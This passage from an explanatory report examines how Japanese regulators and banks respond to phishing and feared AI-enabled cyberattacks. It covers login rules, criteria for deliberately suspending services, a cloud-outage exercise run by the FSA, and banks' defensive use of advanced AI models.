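The evidence is somewhat better for an earlier measure against phishing. In the spring of 2025, criminals used stolen passwords to trade through many customers' accounts at securities firms. In July the FSA asked all the financial firms it supervises to adopt login methods that resist phishing, and in October it revised its supervisory guidelines for securities firms. By July 2026, losses had fallen to a low level but had not stopped. The new logins may not explain the whole decline, because customers had also become more aware of the fraud and criminals may have moved to other targets.

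### Suspending services, exercises and better AI

On 18 June 2026 Masahiko Kato, chair of the Japanese Bankers Association and president of Mizuho Bank, warned that banks might have to suspend cash machines and online banking to protect customers' assets, according to Academic Jobs' *Japan Bankers Association Warns of AI-Enabled Cyberattack Risks to Financial Services*. Firms had already been asked in the joint request to set criteria and procedures for deliberately stopping services.

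Suppose that shutting online banking for a day costs a bank and its customers ¥200 million, while a successful attack would cost ¥20 billion. If a shutdown would certainly prevent the attack, it is worthwhile when the chance of a successful attack that day is above 1%. If a shutdown would work only half the time, the chance has to be above 2%. Nobody knows these probabilities, so it makes sense to agree in advance on simple criteria for a shutdown, such as a serious flaw in the banking system for which no patch exists.

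A suspension could keep new attackers out but would not remove one already inside. It could also worry customers who did not know why they had lost access to their money. There is no good evidence yet from Japanese banks that a deliberate suspension has stopped an attack. The outage at 128 cooperative lenders suggests that services can return after a widespread interruption, but restoring them after an attack could take much longer because staff would first have to make sure the intruder had gone.

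In the year to June 2026, the FSA also took part in an exercise with financial firms and public cloud providers to examine how firms would cope with a failure. In the FSA's example scenario, every service in one of a provider's regions suddenly stops, and news of the failure spreads on social media. A bank has to decide how to keep operating before the provider knows the cause, and later whether it is safe to reconnect. In the exercise itself, participants from each organisation sat in separate rooms and communicated in ways that left a record, such as email, so that everyone could later examine who had known what and when.

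Exercises can show a bank used to calling its own engineers that it may have to make decisions with less information than it expects when a cloud provider fails. The provider has too many customers to answer each one individually, so it generally publishes the same technical information for all of them, at a time it chooses. But participants in the FSA's exercise knew the scenario in advance and did not have to restore real systems, so the exercise tested communication much better than recovery. The FSA warns firms against treating an exercise as an end in itself.

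The English summary of the July 2026 *Analytical Report on IT Resilience in the Financial Sector* advises firms to assume that incidents "may still occur despite preventive measures". Some firms now run recovery drills with a target time, which lets managers check whether they can meet it.

After the October surge, politicians also demanded more action. Stanciuc (2026), in *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records*, reported that Japan's ruling party spoke of "a state of emergency in cyber space". The government promised a package of emergency measures.

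Some Japanese banks have obtained early access to advanced AI models for defence, according to Academic Jobs. The article gives no figures for flaws found or repaired, so it doesn't show whether the models have made the banks safer. A useful measure would be how long a bank takes to repair a flaw after a model finds it. Anthropic has withdrawn such access in Europe, so Japanese banks also need another way to check their software.
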